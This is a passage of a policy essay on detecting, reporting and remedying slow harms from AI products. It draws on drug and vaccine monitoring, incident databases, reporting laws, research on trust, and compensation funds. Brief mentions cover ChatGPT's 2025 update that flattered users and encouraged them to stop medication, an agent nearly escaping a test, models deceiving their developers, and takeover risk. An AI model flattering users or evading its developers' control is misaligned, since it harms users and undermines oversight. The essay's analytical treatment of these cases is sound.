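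A short halt can cost much less than a permanent ban if it gives researchers time to find out whether the danger is real. In the worked example, suppose that the ban's cost of 15 is spread evenly over ten years and that one year of research would show for certain whether the product is dangerous. With a 20% probability of danger, a one-year halt, followed by a ban only if the product proves dangerous, would cost 4.2 on average (1.5 + 0.2 × 13.5), compared with 10 for monitoring.

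That year of research mattered because biologists could test whether weakened laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory. It is harder to name an experiment that would settle whether superintelligence is safe, and a halt without a clear test for ending it could go on indefinitely. The biologists at Asilomar were also restricting their own work and did not have to overcome opposition from a large industry.

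British embryo research shows how a strict rule can prevent a ban. In 1984, six years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization, a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should need a license to study human embryos and should never keep them alive for more than 14 days. The next year, members of Parliament voted by a large majority for a bill to ban such research, but the bill ran out of time. Parliament instead adopted Warnock's approach in 1990. It later allowed more kinds of research, including work on stem cells, but kept the 14-day limit.

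This is a good example of conditions making a technology politically acceptable, but the test of excess can't settle whether they were too strict. People who believe an embryo has the same rights as a child see its destruction as a grave harm, while others see almost no harm in it. Better evidence would not resolve that disagreement. Some disputes about AI companions may be similar, since people disagree about whether a lonely person who is happy with a chatbot has been harmed at all.

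Sometimes an expected public backlash doesn't happen. In the early 2000s, many people thought nanotechnology, which uses extremely small particles and structures, would provoke a backlash like the one against genetically modified food. Campaigners called for a moratorium, and a popular novel described swarms of tiny killer robots. In 2006 about a hundred Germans had trouble breathing after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and the maker withdrew it. Investigators later found that the spray contained no nanoparticles.

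The incident could have become a focusing event, but it did not lead to a general ban. Companies kept selling sunscreens and other products with nanoparticles, and the European Union required labels on cosmetics that contain them. Governments had funded safety research and public consultations early on, and supporters of early action sometimes credit these for the calm. But most people had barely heard of nanotechnology, and many of its products were useful and familiar. It is hard to tell whether early action prevented a backlash or the prediction of one was wrong.

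### Competing views of AI rules

People who disagree about AI rules often have different numbers in mind. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three influential statements about AI, including a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. He believes that more technology can solve any material problem and sees regulators as obstacles to progress. He has written that slowing AI down will cause deaths. For people who share this view, delayed medicines are the obvious warning, because nobody can name the patients a missing drug would have saved.

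In the worked example, Andreessen would put the cost of a ban far above 15. That is reasonable for a ban on AI research in general, if AI would otherwise cure major diseases. But his argument gives little reason to oppose narrow controls that don't restrict medical research, such as an age limit for chatbot companions. Both the benefits he expects and the dangers are forecasts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of more advanced AI, think a halt is proportionate because a mistake could kill everyone. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why they would not rely on monitoring. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could work out what had gone wrong and fix it because they understood every part of the spacecraft. AI companies can't trace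 their models' behavior in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI capable of destroying humanity would not make clumsy mistakes first, so there might never be a clear warning.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, monitoring prevents almost none of the harm. In the worked example, if the harm is 10,000 and monitoring prevents none of it, the ban is better whenever the probability of the harm is above 0.13% (2 + 10,000p = 15). This reasoning can justify banning almost anything that somebody imagines could end the world, so it still matters whether the probability is realistic. They think it is very high. Their critics can also question whether a ban would work, because it might cost a great deal and prevent little if even one powerful country ignored it.

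They also expect governments to respond to warnings too weakly, whereas the usual prediction is a backlash. Their example is risky virus research, which continued largely unrestricted after COVID-19 even though scientists could not rule out that a laboratory leak caused the pandemic. The Hugging Face break-in fits their prediction so far, since it has led to a lawsuit and official inquiries but no halt.

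Other critics see warnings about overregulation as a lobbying tactic. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research center that studies the power of technology companies, says these companies support some rules to prevent bolder ones. For example, she says they call for regulation of models above a certain threshold, which leaves out the products they already sell. She thinks the public is right to distrust the industry, because self-regulation has failed before.

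Industries have a record of exaggerating the cost of regulation. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes how chemical companies greatly overstated the cost of stricter limits on vinyl chloride, a chemical that gave some workers a rare liver cancer. Hansen and Tickner argue that claims of overregulation are a deliberate strategy for some industry groups. This record is a good reason to check a company's cost estimates, but it doesn't make them false. Evidence that a control is too strong can also come from people who report no financial interest in the result, such as the researchers who found that closing reactors killed people in Japan.

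### Trust or trustworthiness

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill questions whether keeping the public's trust is the right aim. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 lectures for the BBC, and in later talks, she argued that people should want trust to be well placed, which means trusting those who are honest, competent and reliable and distrusting those who aren't. More trust would only have cost a fraudster's victims more money. Companies and officials should therefore try to be trustworthy and give people the evidence to judge whether they are.

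If the aim is only to keep public confidence and avoid strict laws, a company can succeed by hiding a harm well, making a visible but useless change, or supporting a weak law that calms people down. By O'Neill's standard, public confidence in British beef was too high long before it collapsed.

When polls show that trust fell after a company concealed a harm, the public may be correcting a mistake, and trying to reverse the fall without changing the company would make things worse. Those who want to build trust in AI so that more people use it, such as the Tony Blair Institute, first have to show that the products deserve that trust.

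But trustworthy people can also lose trust. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. Much larger studies found no link. Health agencies were right to keep recommending the vaccine, but fewer British children were vaccinated because their parents did not believe the agencies. Public confidence therefore still matters even if O'Neill's argument is correct, because mistaken distrust can do as much damage as an excessive law.

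## Monitoring AI after release

A company can show that it deserves trust only if somebody collects evidence about how its products affect people. AI companies test their models before release, but tests that last a few weeks can't reveal harms that take years to appear. Proposals for monitoring AI after release are based mostly on systems in medicine and aviation, where regulators have gathered reports of harm for decades. Those systems are good at finding sudden, unusual harms but much worse at finding slow, common ones.

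### Reports from doctors and pilots

Thalidomide had been on sale for four years before doctors connected it with birth defects. In late 1961 Widukind Lenz, a German pediatrician, and William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, separately noticed that mothers who had taken the drug were having babies with severely shortened limbs. Such defects are so rare that a few cases raised suspicion. But nobody was collecting reports, so a doctor who had seen one case had no easy way to learn of the others. Britain began its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, asking doctors to report suspected side effects, and the World Health Organization started pooling reports from several countries in 1968.

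The United States has a similar system for vaccines, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, runs it with the drug regulator. Manufacturers must pass on any report they receive, and doctors, patients and parents can send their own. The system is passive, meaning officials wait for reports instead of looking for cases.

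Aviation also began collecting reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about how low they could fly. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the government set up a confidential system for pilots and air traffic controllers to report such mistakes. NASA runs it because NASA can't punish anyone, and its staff remove names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days.

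Confidential reporting would suit sudden AI failures, such as an agent that almost escapes from a test. It would do less for slow harms, such as people losing a skill over three years, because these don't produce near misses that people could report.

### The RotaShield investigation

In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in small children. In the trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 unvaccinated infants developed intussusception, a condition in which part of the bowel folds into the next part and blocks it. The difference could easily have been due to chance. As a precaution, the vaccine's leaflet listed the condition as a possible side effect, and officials watched for reports of it in VAERS.

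CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published in July 1999, describes the first 15 reports. On their own, these reports did not show that the vaccine caused the condition, because about 51 in every 100,000 infants develop it each year anyway. Doctors had given roughly 1.5 million doses, so even if the vaccine were harmless, about 15 infants would have fallen ill by coincidence in the week after a dose (1,500,000 × 0.00051 ÷ 52 ≈ 14.7). VAERS had received 12 reports of infants who fell ill that soon.

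But doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number was probably higher. CDC therefore looked at two groups of infants whose cases could be found in hospital records, without relying on doctors to report them. At Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider in California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, after adjusting for age. This result depended on a single case, and the true figure could plausibly have been anything from 0.7 to 50. Investigators in Minnesota found a similar rate from three cases. None of the evidence was conclusive, but all of it suggested a higher rate after vaccination. CDC asked doctors to postpone the vaccine until November, which did little harm because the rotavirus season was still months away in most of the country.

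Larger studies confirmed the link between RotaShield and intussusception. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that the risk rose 20 to 30 times in the two weeks after the first dose, causing one or two extra cases for every 10,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999, less than 14 months after it was licensed. By then confirmed cases had risen from 15 to 101, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. Doctors had largely stopped giving the vaccine in July, so most of the additional cases had probably occurred earlier but gone unreported.

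This excellent monitoring made the decision better informed, but it did not lead to a mild response or ensure one that was proportionate for the world. Giving RotaShield to all of the roughly four million babies born in America each year would have caused 400 to 800 bowel obstructions a year, nearly all treatable. CDC estimated that rotavirus put 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killed 20. Worldwide it killed about 600,000. American officials thought that rehydration could prevent most of the severe complications at home, so the country could do without the vaccine. Poorer countries had much more to lose, and replacements did not arrive until the mid-2000s.

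### What a pile of reports can show

Regulators now use statistics to decide which reports to investigate. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares how often a problem appears in reports about one product with how often it appears in reports about others:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports about the product that mention the problem, and *b* is the number that don't. *c* and *d* are the corresponding numbers for all other products.

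Suppose a regulator has 200 reports about one chatbot, and 20 of them mention emotional dependence. It also has 5,000 reports about other chatbots, and 100 of those mention dependence. The share of reports mentioning dependence is 10% for the first chatbot and 2% for the others, so the ratio is 5. Analysts often look more closely at a ratio of 2 or more if there are at least three cases and a statistical test suggests that chance is unlikely to explain it.

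A ratio of 5 doesn't mean the chatbot is five times as dangerous. The regulator doesn't know how many people use each product, or what share of those harmed send a report. The 20 reports could come from a product with 20,000 users or one with 20 million. The ratio can also change a lot while the danger stays the same.

| Situation | Reports mentioning dependence | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 of 200 | 5 |
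| A news story prompts 20 more people to report dependence | 40 of 220 | 9.1 |
| A billing error prompts 600 unrelated complaints | 20 of 800 | 1.25 |

*Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024* counts 11,152 reports of intussusception after vaccination, with 74% from the Americas and 0.5% from Africa. African children are unlikely to be that much safer, so the gap probably reflects which countries have the staff and systems to collect reports.

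Another weakness of the PRR for AI is that it compares products with one another. If every chatbot makes its users equally dependent, each has a ratio of about 1 and none is flagged. Checking many combinations also produces false leads. If analysts tested 1,000 harmless pairs of product and symptom, and each had a 5% chance of looking suspicious, they would get about 50 false leads. Reports can therefore suggest a harm, but other studies have to determine whether it is real and how common it is.

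### Why Vioxx took five years

The harm from RotaShield was fairly easy to detect because it greatly increased the risk of an uncommon condition within days. The harm from Vioxx, a painkiller that the American company Merck began selling in 1999, was much harder to detect. Vioxx made heart attacks more likely, but many of its users were older people with arthritis, among whom heart attacks are already common. A doctor whose patient had one would seldom suspect the painkiller.

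The first strong clue came in 2000, when Merck reported that patients taking Vioxx in a trial had several times as many heart attacks as patients taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The company argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. Merck withdrew Vioxx only in September 2004, after another trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it as among those taking a placebo. The difference became clear after 18 months of use. About 20 million Americans had taken the drug by the time Merck withdrew it. David Graham, a scientist at the US drug regulator, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease.

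Even many individual reports would probably not have shown how many of the heart attacks would have happened without Vioxx. Only a comparison group could show that. The evidence also allowed two explanations, and the company with the most at stake chose the reassuring one. AI companies that study their own chatbots will be tempted to do the same.

### How large a study has to be

Suppose that 10% of adults are severely lonely, and that years of daily chatbot use would raise this to 11%. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the rise (its "power") and accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. The number of people they need in each group is approximately:

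n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.11, the formula gives about 14,700 users and as many non-users. Because the squared difference is in the denominator, detecting small effects requires very large samples.

| Rise in severe loneliness | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | about 200 |
| From 10% to 15% | about 680 |
| From 10% to 12% | about 3,800 |
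| From 10% to 11% | about 14,700 |

A rise of one percentage point in severe loneliness among 100 million users would mean a million more severely lonely people. The trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and MIT had 981 participants in total. The survey of Character.AI users lost 63% of its participants in about a year. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 40,000 people per group to end up with 14,700.

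Finding a comparison group may be even harder than recruiting so many people. Adults who avoid chatbots probably differ from users in age, work and temperament, and any of these could affect loneliness. Researchers could give a random group free access or pay people to stop using chatbots, but few participants would agree to go without for five years. They could also compare places or workplaces that got a product at different times, as economists did with Facebook at American colleges, but this becomes harder once nearly everybody has access.

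If a study takes five years, companies will have replaced the chatbots it began with several times before it ends, and they could fairly say that the results describe an old product. Researchers would have to record which version people used and what had changed, but at present outsiders often can't find this out.

### Data that could reveal slow harms

The best way to study slow harms is probably a cohort study, which follows the same people for years and compares those exposed to something with those who weren't. In 1951 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill asked British doctors about their smoking habits, and about 40,000 replied. They then tracked who died and of what, and within a few years had strong evidence that smokers were much more likely to die of lung cancer. Researchers could add questions about AI to long-running health and education surveys now, which would be cheaper than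 starting new ones. Surveys that began before ChatGPT was released also have data on what their participants were like beforehand.

Companies could add data on how people use chatbots, which surveys can't measure well. For example, users could agree to let researchers link their hours of use to their survey answers. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines. Chat records are very private, though, and their authors can sometimes be identified even after names are removed.

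Anthropic's Clio system groups Claude conversations by topic and can reveal unexpected uses. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that collecting all chats is different from asking people what went wrong. A record of conversations also ends when the user closes the app, so it can't show whether the person then called a friend or lost a job.

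Dai and colleagues propose that people should be able to report bad experiences with a particular AI system to a body that looks for patterns and acts on them. That body could be the company that makes the system, an organization that uses it (such as a hospital), or an outsider (such as a regulator or charity). The researchers know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

The main example Dai and colleagues give is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 that made it flatter its users. People complained online that it encouraged them to stop taking medication and endorsed conspiracy theories, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem. But the flattery was easy to notice, affected nearly everyone and made for funny screenshots. Dai and colleagues note that many serious faults would never spread on social media. Gradual dependence is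 probably one of them, since people who enjoy talking to a chatbot have little reason to complain.

Less direct evidence may help researchers study such harms. In separate research, the same group found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially on a ChatGPT forum after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. Researchers could have spotted the change almost as it happened and used it to decide what to study next, although the posts can't show how many people were using ChatGPT this way or whether it harmed them.

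### AI incident databases

The public AI Incident Database, which anyone can add to, held about 1,200 incidents by October 2025. The OECD runs another database that gathers cases from the news. Both are poorly suited to recording slow harms, because journalists mostly report events. A third database, AIAAIC, defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event", which would exclude most long-term harms.

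Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask how to count a harm that one model does to many people. If a chatbot makes a million people slightly lonelier, that could count as one incident, a million incidents or none. They add that companies may be unable to detect such spread-out harms in their own data, which leaves the people affected to discover them. Automatic monitoring also misses many ordinary technical failures. In a study they cite of AI cloud services, people rather than software reported 38.3% of the incidents.

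A rising count of incident reports is also hard to interpret. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that the count depends on how dangerous each use is, how much people use the product and how likely they are to report a problem. If the number of users doubled and each harmed user became 50% more likely to report the harm, reports would triple (2 × 1.5 = 3) even if each use were no more dangerous than before.

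Public health agencies face the same difficulty at the start of an epidemic, when they have to act on incomplete counts. Abraham and colleagues therefore suggest that experts should place each type of AI harm in one of six phases:

1. Nobody has recorded a case.
2. Cases are rare.
3. Cases are growing faster than use, with no effective controls.
4. Cases are common and steady, with no effective controls.
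5. Cases are common, but controls have made them fewer and less severe.
6. Cases are rare because controls work.

A harm can return to an earlier phase if a control stops working. Each phase may need a different response, from watching for early signs to compulsory reporting and audits.

Abraham and colleagues tried this on 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2014 and early 2025. Self-driving cars are about the easiest case in AI, because companies testing them in California must report collisions and the miles they drive. Even so, the database had no incidents in 57% of the months, and reports arrived an average of 170 days late. The researchers concluded that a statistical model alone couldn't identify the phase reliably but could help experts judge it. They had no equivalent of miles driven for deepfakes, so they estimated use from the popularity of deepfake software on a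 site for programmers.

The phases would help with slow harms mainly because they let people act before they have exact numbers. But a slow harm would stay in phase 1 until somebody recognized the first cases. Abraham and colleagues describe phase 1 as an absence of evidence rather than evidence that the product is safe.

### What the law requires

Bommasani and colleagues recommended in 2025 that California set up a system for reporting harms from AI, partly so that regulators could use their existing powers where the reports showed a need. Several laws now require some reporting, but they differ a lot in what they count as reportable.

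The EU's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to somebody's health, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. As Sidhu and colleagues describe, companies generally have 15 days to report, but only ten after a death and two after serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm can be indirect, so the definition could cover a person who became severely ill after months of using a chatbot, if somebody linked the illness to the chatbot, but it would not cover a slight increase in loneliness among a million people.

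The Act also requires providers of "high-risk" systems to keep collecting data on how their products perform. This is the broadest of these duties and the most relevant to slow harms. High-risk uses include hiring and education, so the monitoring might reveal, for example, that a hiring system was increasingly rejecting older applicants. It is less likely to reveal that firms were hiring fewer junior staff because of AI, since that could happen even if every system performed perfectly. Most chatbots that people use for companionship are not classed as high-risk.

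California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, they must report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Such incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Developers must also report a model that deceives them in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, even if nobody has been hurt. But the law defines a catastrophic risk by the damage from a single incident, which excludes nearly every slow harm.

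New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition. It gives large developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. It will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditors could look into slow harms, but they probably won't unless a developer's safety plan covers those harms.

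California's companion chatbot law comes closer to monitoring a slow harm. From July 2027, companies must tell the state each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress, or that companies had become better at noticing it.

| Duty | Does it reach slow harms? |
|---|---|
| EU: report serious incidents | Only severe cases that someone links to AI |
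| EU: monitor high-risk systems | Yes, for some uses, such as hiring and education |
| California and New York: report critical safety incidents | Hardly ever |
| Illinois: independent audits | Possibly, if the developer's safety plan covers them |
| California: report referrals to crisis services | Partly, for suicidal users of companion chatbots |

Lawmakers have concentrated on catastrophes and serious injuries. That choice is defensible because those harms could be far worse, but it means companies could obey every American incident-reporting rule without learning whether their products make people lonelier or less skilled.

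### Who finds the failures

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dating from 2020 to 2026. They used software to search the incident reports for evidence that companies had done what the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework call for. In 77.1% of cases, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires. Of the incidents serious enough to require a report to the authorities, 82.9% showed no sign of one. Companies withdrew or suspended the system in 57.5% of cases, but mostly after outsiders had exposed the harm.

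These figures don't show that companies broke the law in three-quarters of cases. The EU adopted the AI Act only in 2024 and gave companies time to comply, so for most of the period nobody had a duty to follow it. The Act also doesn't apply to every system in a worldwide database. A company could also have monitored its product without any journalist mentioning it. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing evidence is different from proven noncompliance, though they often call both "non-compliant".

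Of the 480 AI failures in the study, companies themselves detected only 24, or 5%. The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits. The real share detected by companies is probably higher, because faults they find and fix quietly may never appear in a public database. Even so, the public usually hears about AI failures from someone other than the company.

Mumtaz and colleagues also found that 87.5% of the failures companies detected themselves met the AI Act's monitoring standard at least partly, compared with 5.3% of the other failures. They suggest that internal monitoring may be the most useful thing a company can do. But their software assessed monitoring partly by how an incident was detected, so much of this gap follows from the definition. The result is little evidence of whether monitoring makes companies behave better in other ways.

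### Pausing a vaccine

Publishing the harms that monitoring finds might reduce public confidence, whereas the argument about backlash assumes that finding a harm early protects it. Two vaccine pauses in 2021 offer a test of that assumption.

On 13 April 2021 American officials recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare type of blood clot. They lifted it ten days later. Critics worried that the pause would frighten people away from all the vaccines. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, analyzed online surveys of 56,193 unvaccinated Americans before, during and after it. The share who were hesitant was already rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause. It rose by 0.4 points a day during the pause and then leveled off. (Some of the rise may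 have come from willing people getting vaccinated and leaving the group.)

When the researchers described the pause to unvaccinated people, 48.3% said it made them less willing to take the paused vaccine. More surprisingly, 43.1% said it made them less willing to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines, which use a different technology and were not under investigation. This is strong spillover, though it is self-reported.

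Trust in the system that had found the problem held up better. The pause did not change trust in it for 40.1% of respondents and raised it for 33.9%. The effect depended heavily on whether people already trusted the CDC.

| Effect of the pause on trust in vaccine safety monitoring | People who trusted CDC (%) | People who did not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 46.6 | 19.1 |
| Lowered it | 13.3 | 51.6 |

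Salmon and colleagues conclude that public attitudes may be more resilient than officials fear. The trend in their survey data supports this better than the answers to their direct questions do, because people are not very good at judging what changed their minds. Only 5–7% of the people invited to the surveys took part, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

In March 2021, 19 of the 28 European countries in one study paused the AstraZeneca vaccine for about a week because of blood clots, while nine carried on. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared vaccination in the two groups before and after the pause. First-dose uptake in the countries that paused ended up about 0.5 percentage points lower than expected, a difference well within the range of chance.

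This is reassuring but imprecise, since the true effect could plausibly have been about six points in either direction. People in the nine other countries also heard about the clots and the pauses, so the comparison can't measure any effect the news had everywhere. A poll taken that month found that more people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy thought the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe than safe. Jain and Lorgelly also left out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using it. Their study is fair evidence that a short pause does little additional damage once the news is out.

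### Being open about drawbacks

Experiments can separate trust in a product from trust in the people responsible for it. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, showed different descriptions of a vaccine to more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Clear information about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

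Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, argues in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that hesitation based on honest information is easier to deal with, because officials can still explain why the benefits outweigh the risks. That is harder once people think officials are hiding something, as British ministers found during the BSE crisis.

The result suggests that if AI companies disclose harms that develop slowly, people may trust them more but use their products less. A health agency can accept that because it will need the public's trust in the next epidemic, but a chatbot company would lose subscribers immediately and might benefit little from the added trust for years.

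Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, found a similar trade-off for nuclear power. They gave British participants either a persuasive text or a balanced one that also covered risks and gaps in the evidence. People found the balanced text on nuclear power more trustworthy, but those who read the persuasive text supported nuclear power more. For COVID-19 vaccines, readers of the two texts trusted them about equally and were about equally willing to be vaccinated. On both subjects, people who were already skeptical trusted the balanced text more. That is encouraging for AI, since companies most need to convince skeptics.

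Openness can still go wrong if it exaggerates doubt. In 2025 the CDC changed its website to suggest that a link between vaccines and autism could not be ruled out, although large studies had found none. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old text, the new text or neither. Those who read the new text thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the agency less. This doesn't contradict the findings of Petersen and colleagues, who tested clear statements about a vaccine's drawbacks rather than doubts the evidence did not support. With AI, it will often be harder to tell real drawbacks from unsupported doubts, because researchers still disagree about most of the suspected slow harms.

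All these experiments measured people's reactions soon after they read a short text, usually one about health authorities. A company that publishes bad news about its own product may get less credit than a health authority, since people may wonder what it left out. Nobody seems to have measured whether OpenAI gained or lost trust by publishing the unfavorable results of its trial with MIT.

During the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause, most people who trusted CDC were reassured or unmoved when it found a problem, but about half of those who distrusted it saw the discovery as another reason for distrust. Most Americans already doubt that their government can regulate AI effectively. If they react like the people who distrusted CDC, even honest monitoring of AI could lower trust at first. Monitoring might do better if the findings came from independent experts, because more Americans would trust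 them with the job.

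## Remediation and the repair of trust

Monitoring protects people only if someone acts on the findings. Slow harms complicate every step of remediation, from stopping the harm to accounting for what happened, but they complicate compensation the most.

### Stopping a harm and correcting its cause

The company that runs an AI product is usually the only one that can stop a harm quickly. Pausing the product requires less proof than the other steps, because the company can end the pause if its suspicion turns out to be wrong. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT within days in April 2025. It later explained that it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which probably rewarded flattery. Some of its testers had felt the model was slightly off, but trial users liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company promised to let such concerns block future releases.

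That correction was fairly easy because the fault came from one update and OpenAI still had the previous version. A chatbot that makes some people dependent may have no such fault, because the patience and warmth that draw them in may be what other users value most. An abrupt fix can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days.

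Character.AI barred minors from open-ended conversations in November 2025, about 21 months after Sewell Setzer's death, phasing the change in with a daily time limit. The company could do this without knowing exactly which feature was dangerous, which is an advantage of restricting a product over repairing it. But the restriction depends on identifying minors correctly and does not protect vulnerable adults.

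It isn't clear who should remedy job losses caused by AI. An AI company can't reverse an employer's hiring decisions, and each employer may have acted reasonably. Any remedy would probably have to come from governments, which would need to know roughly how many jobs AI had eliminated and in which occupations.

Even when one company is clearly responsible for an AI failure, it may not have had a plan for responding. Mumtaz and colleagues found signs of such a plan in only 7.3% of the AI failures they studied, though news reports would often leave out a plan even if one existed.

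### Why most victims of a slow harm can't prove it

To win compensation in court, people usually have to show that the product more likely than not caused their injury. That is difficult when the injury was already common. If a product multiplies a risk by R, the share of cases among its users that it caused is roughly:

(R − 1) / R

The share exceeds one half only if the product more than doubles the risk.

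| Product and harm | Risk multiplied by | Share of users' cases it caused |
|---|---|---|
| RotaShield and bowel obstruction soon after the first dose | 20–30 | 95–97% |
| Vioxx and heart attacks or strokes | about 2 | about 50% |
| Imaginary chatbot that raises severe loneliness from 10% to 11% | 1.1 | 9% |

With 100 million users, the imaginary chatbot would make a million people severely lonely, in addition to 10 million who would have been lonely anyway. None of the 11 million could show from the statistics alone that the chatbot had probably caused their loneliness, so the company would owe nothing for the million cases it had caused.

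Individual evidence can change this. The parents of Adam Raine have his conversations with ChatGPT, which are much better evidence than an average across all users. But such records mainly help when a conversation was plainly dangerous, because thousands of pleasant conversations would not show whether they made somebody lonely.

### A fund for vaccine injuries

The United States faced a version of this problem with vaccines. In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of a whooping cough vaccine, alleging that it had caused brain damage. Prices soared and supplies ran short. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays people without requiring proof that the manufacturer was at fault.

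*The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a program in which people who believe a vaccine injured them file a petition against the government instead of suing the manufacturer. One of up to eight court officers, called special masters, decides each petition. A tax of $0.75 on each dose funds the payments. People who reject the decision can still sue, but Congress limited what they can sue for.

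An official table lists the injuries linked to each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If a petitioner's injury matches the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it, unless the government proves another cause. Other petitioners have to offer a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

*Data & Statistics* (2026), from HRSA, the health agency that helps run the federal vaccine injury compensation program, gives totals up to 1 August 2026. People had filed about 30,100 petitions since 1988. Of the 26,670 decided, about half (13,310) led to compensation. The fund had paid injured people about $5 billion and lawyers another $650 million, including many lawyers whose clients lost. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. The agency says that roughly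 one person received compensation for every million doses distributed from 2006 to 2024, but its figures give nearly two (11,050 people for 5.65 billion doses).

The program is slower and less predictable than its supporters hoped. A decision takes two to three years on average, and more than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025. *No-fault vaccine insurance* (1999) examined 786 disputed claims from the program's first eight years and found that success depended partly on which lawyer, expert witnesses and special master a petitioner had.

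The table can also become political. In 2017 the health secretary added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections. In January 2021 the department issued a rule removing them, but later rescinded it. Even a no-fault fund has to decide what caused an injury. Thousands of parents had earlier claimed that vaccines caused their children's autism, which the table did not list. After the special masters rejected test cases, they dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in 2011 and 2012, most of them about autism.

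### Whether compensation sustains confidence

The program seems to have achieved its main aim of keeping manufacturers in the market. There is much less evidence that it made the public trust vaccines. *COVID-19 Rapid Evidence Profile #22* (Bhuiya, Waddell and colleagues, 2020) found only three highly relevant studies of this question. One linked the program to higher vaccination rates, but many other things changed after 1988. Another found no evidence that adding two adult vaccines to the program would lead more people to take them. In a fourth, less relevant study, doctors who knew about the program were no more likely than others to encourage reluctant parents to vaccinate.

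Officials tend to be more optimistic. In *Global landscape analysis of no-fault compensation programmes for vaccine injuries*, officials from countries with such programs named public confidence as one of the main benefits. But they also said too few people knew the programs existed, which limits how much the programs can reassure the public.

Compensation schemes that reject nearly all applicants may do harm. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) covers an American program that handles injuries from COVID-19 vaccines. *The unheard 'scandal'* (Gyurko and Macleod, 2026) describes the British scheme, which pays a fixed £120,000 to people assessed as at least 60% disabled.

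| Scheme | Claims decided | Claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
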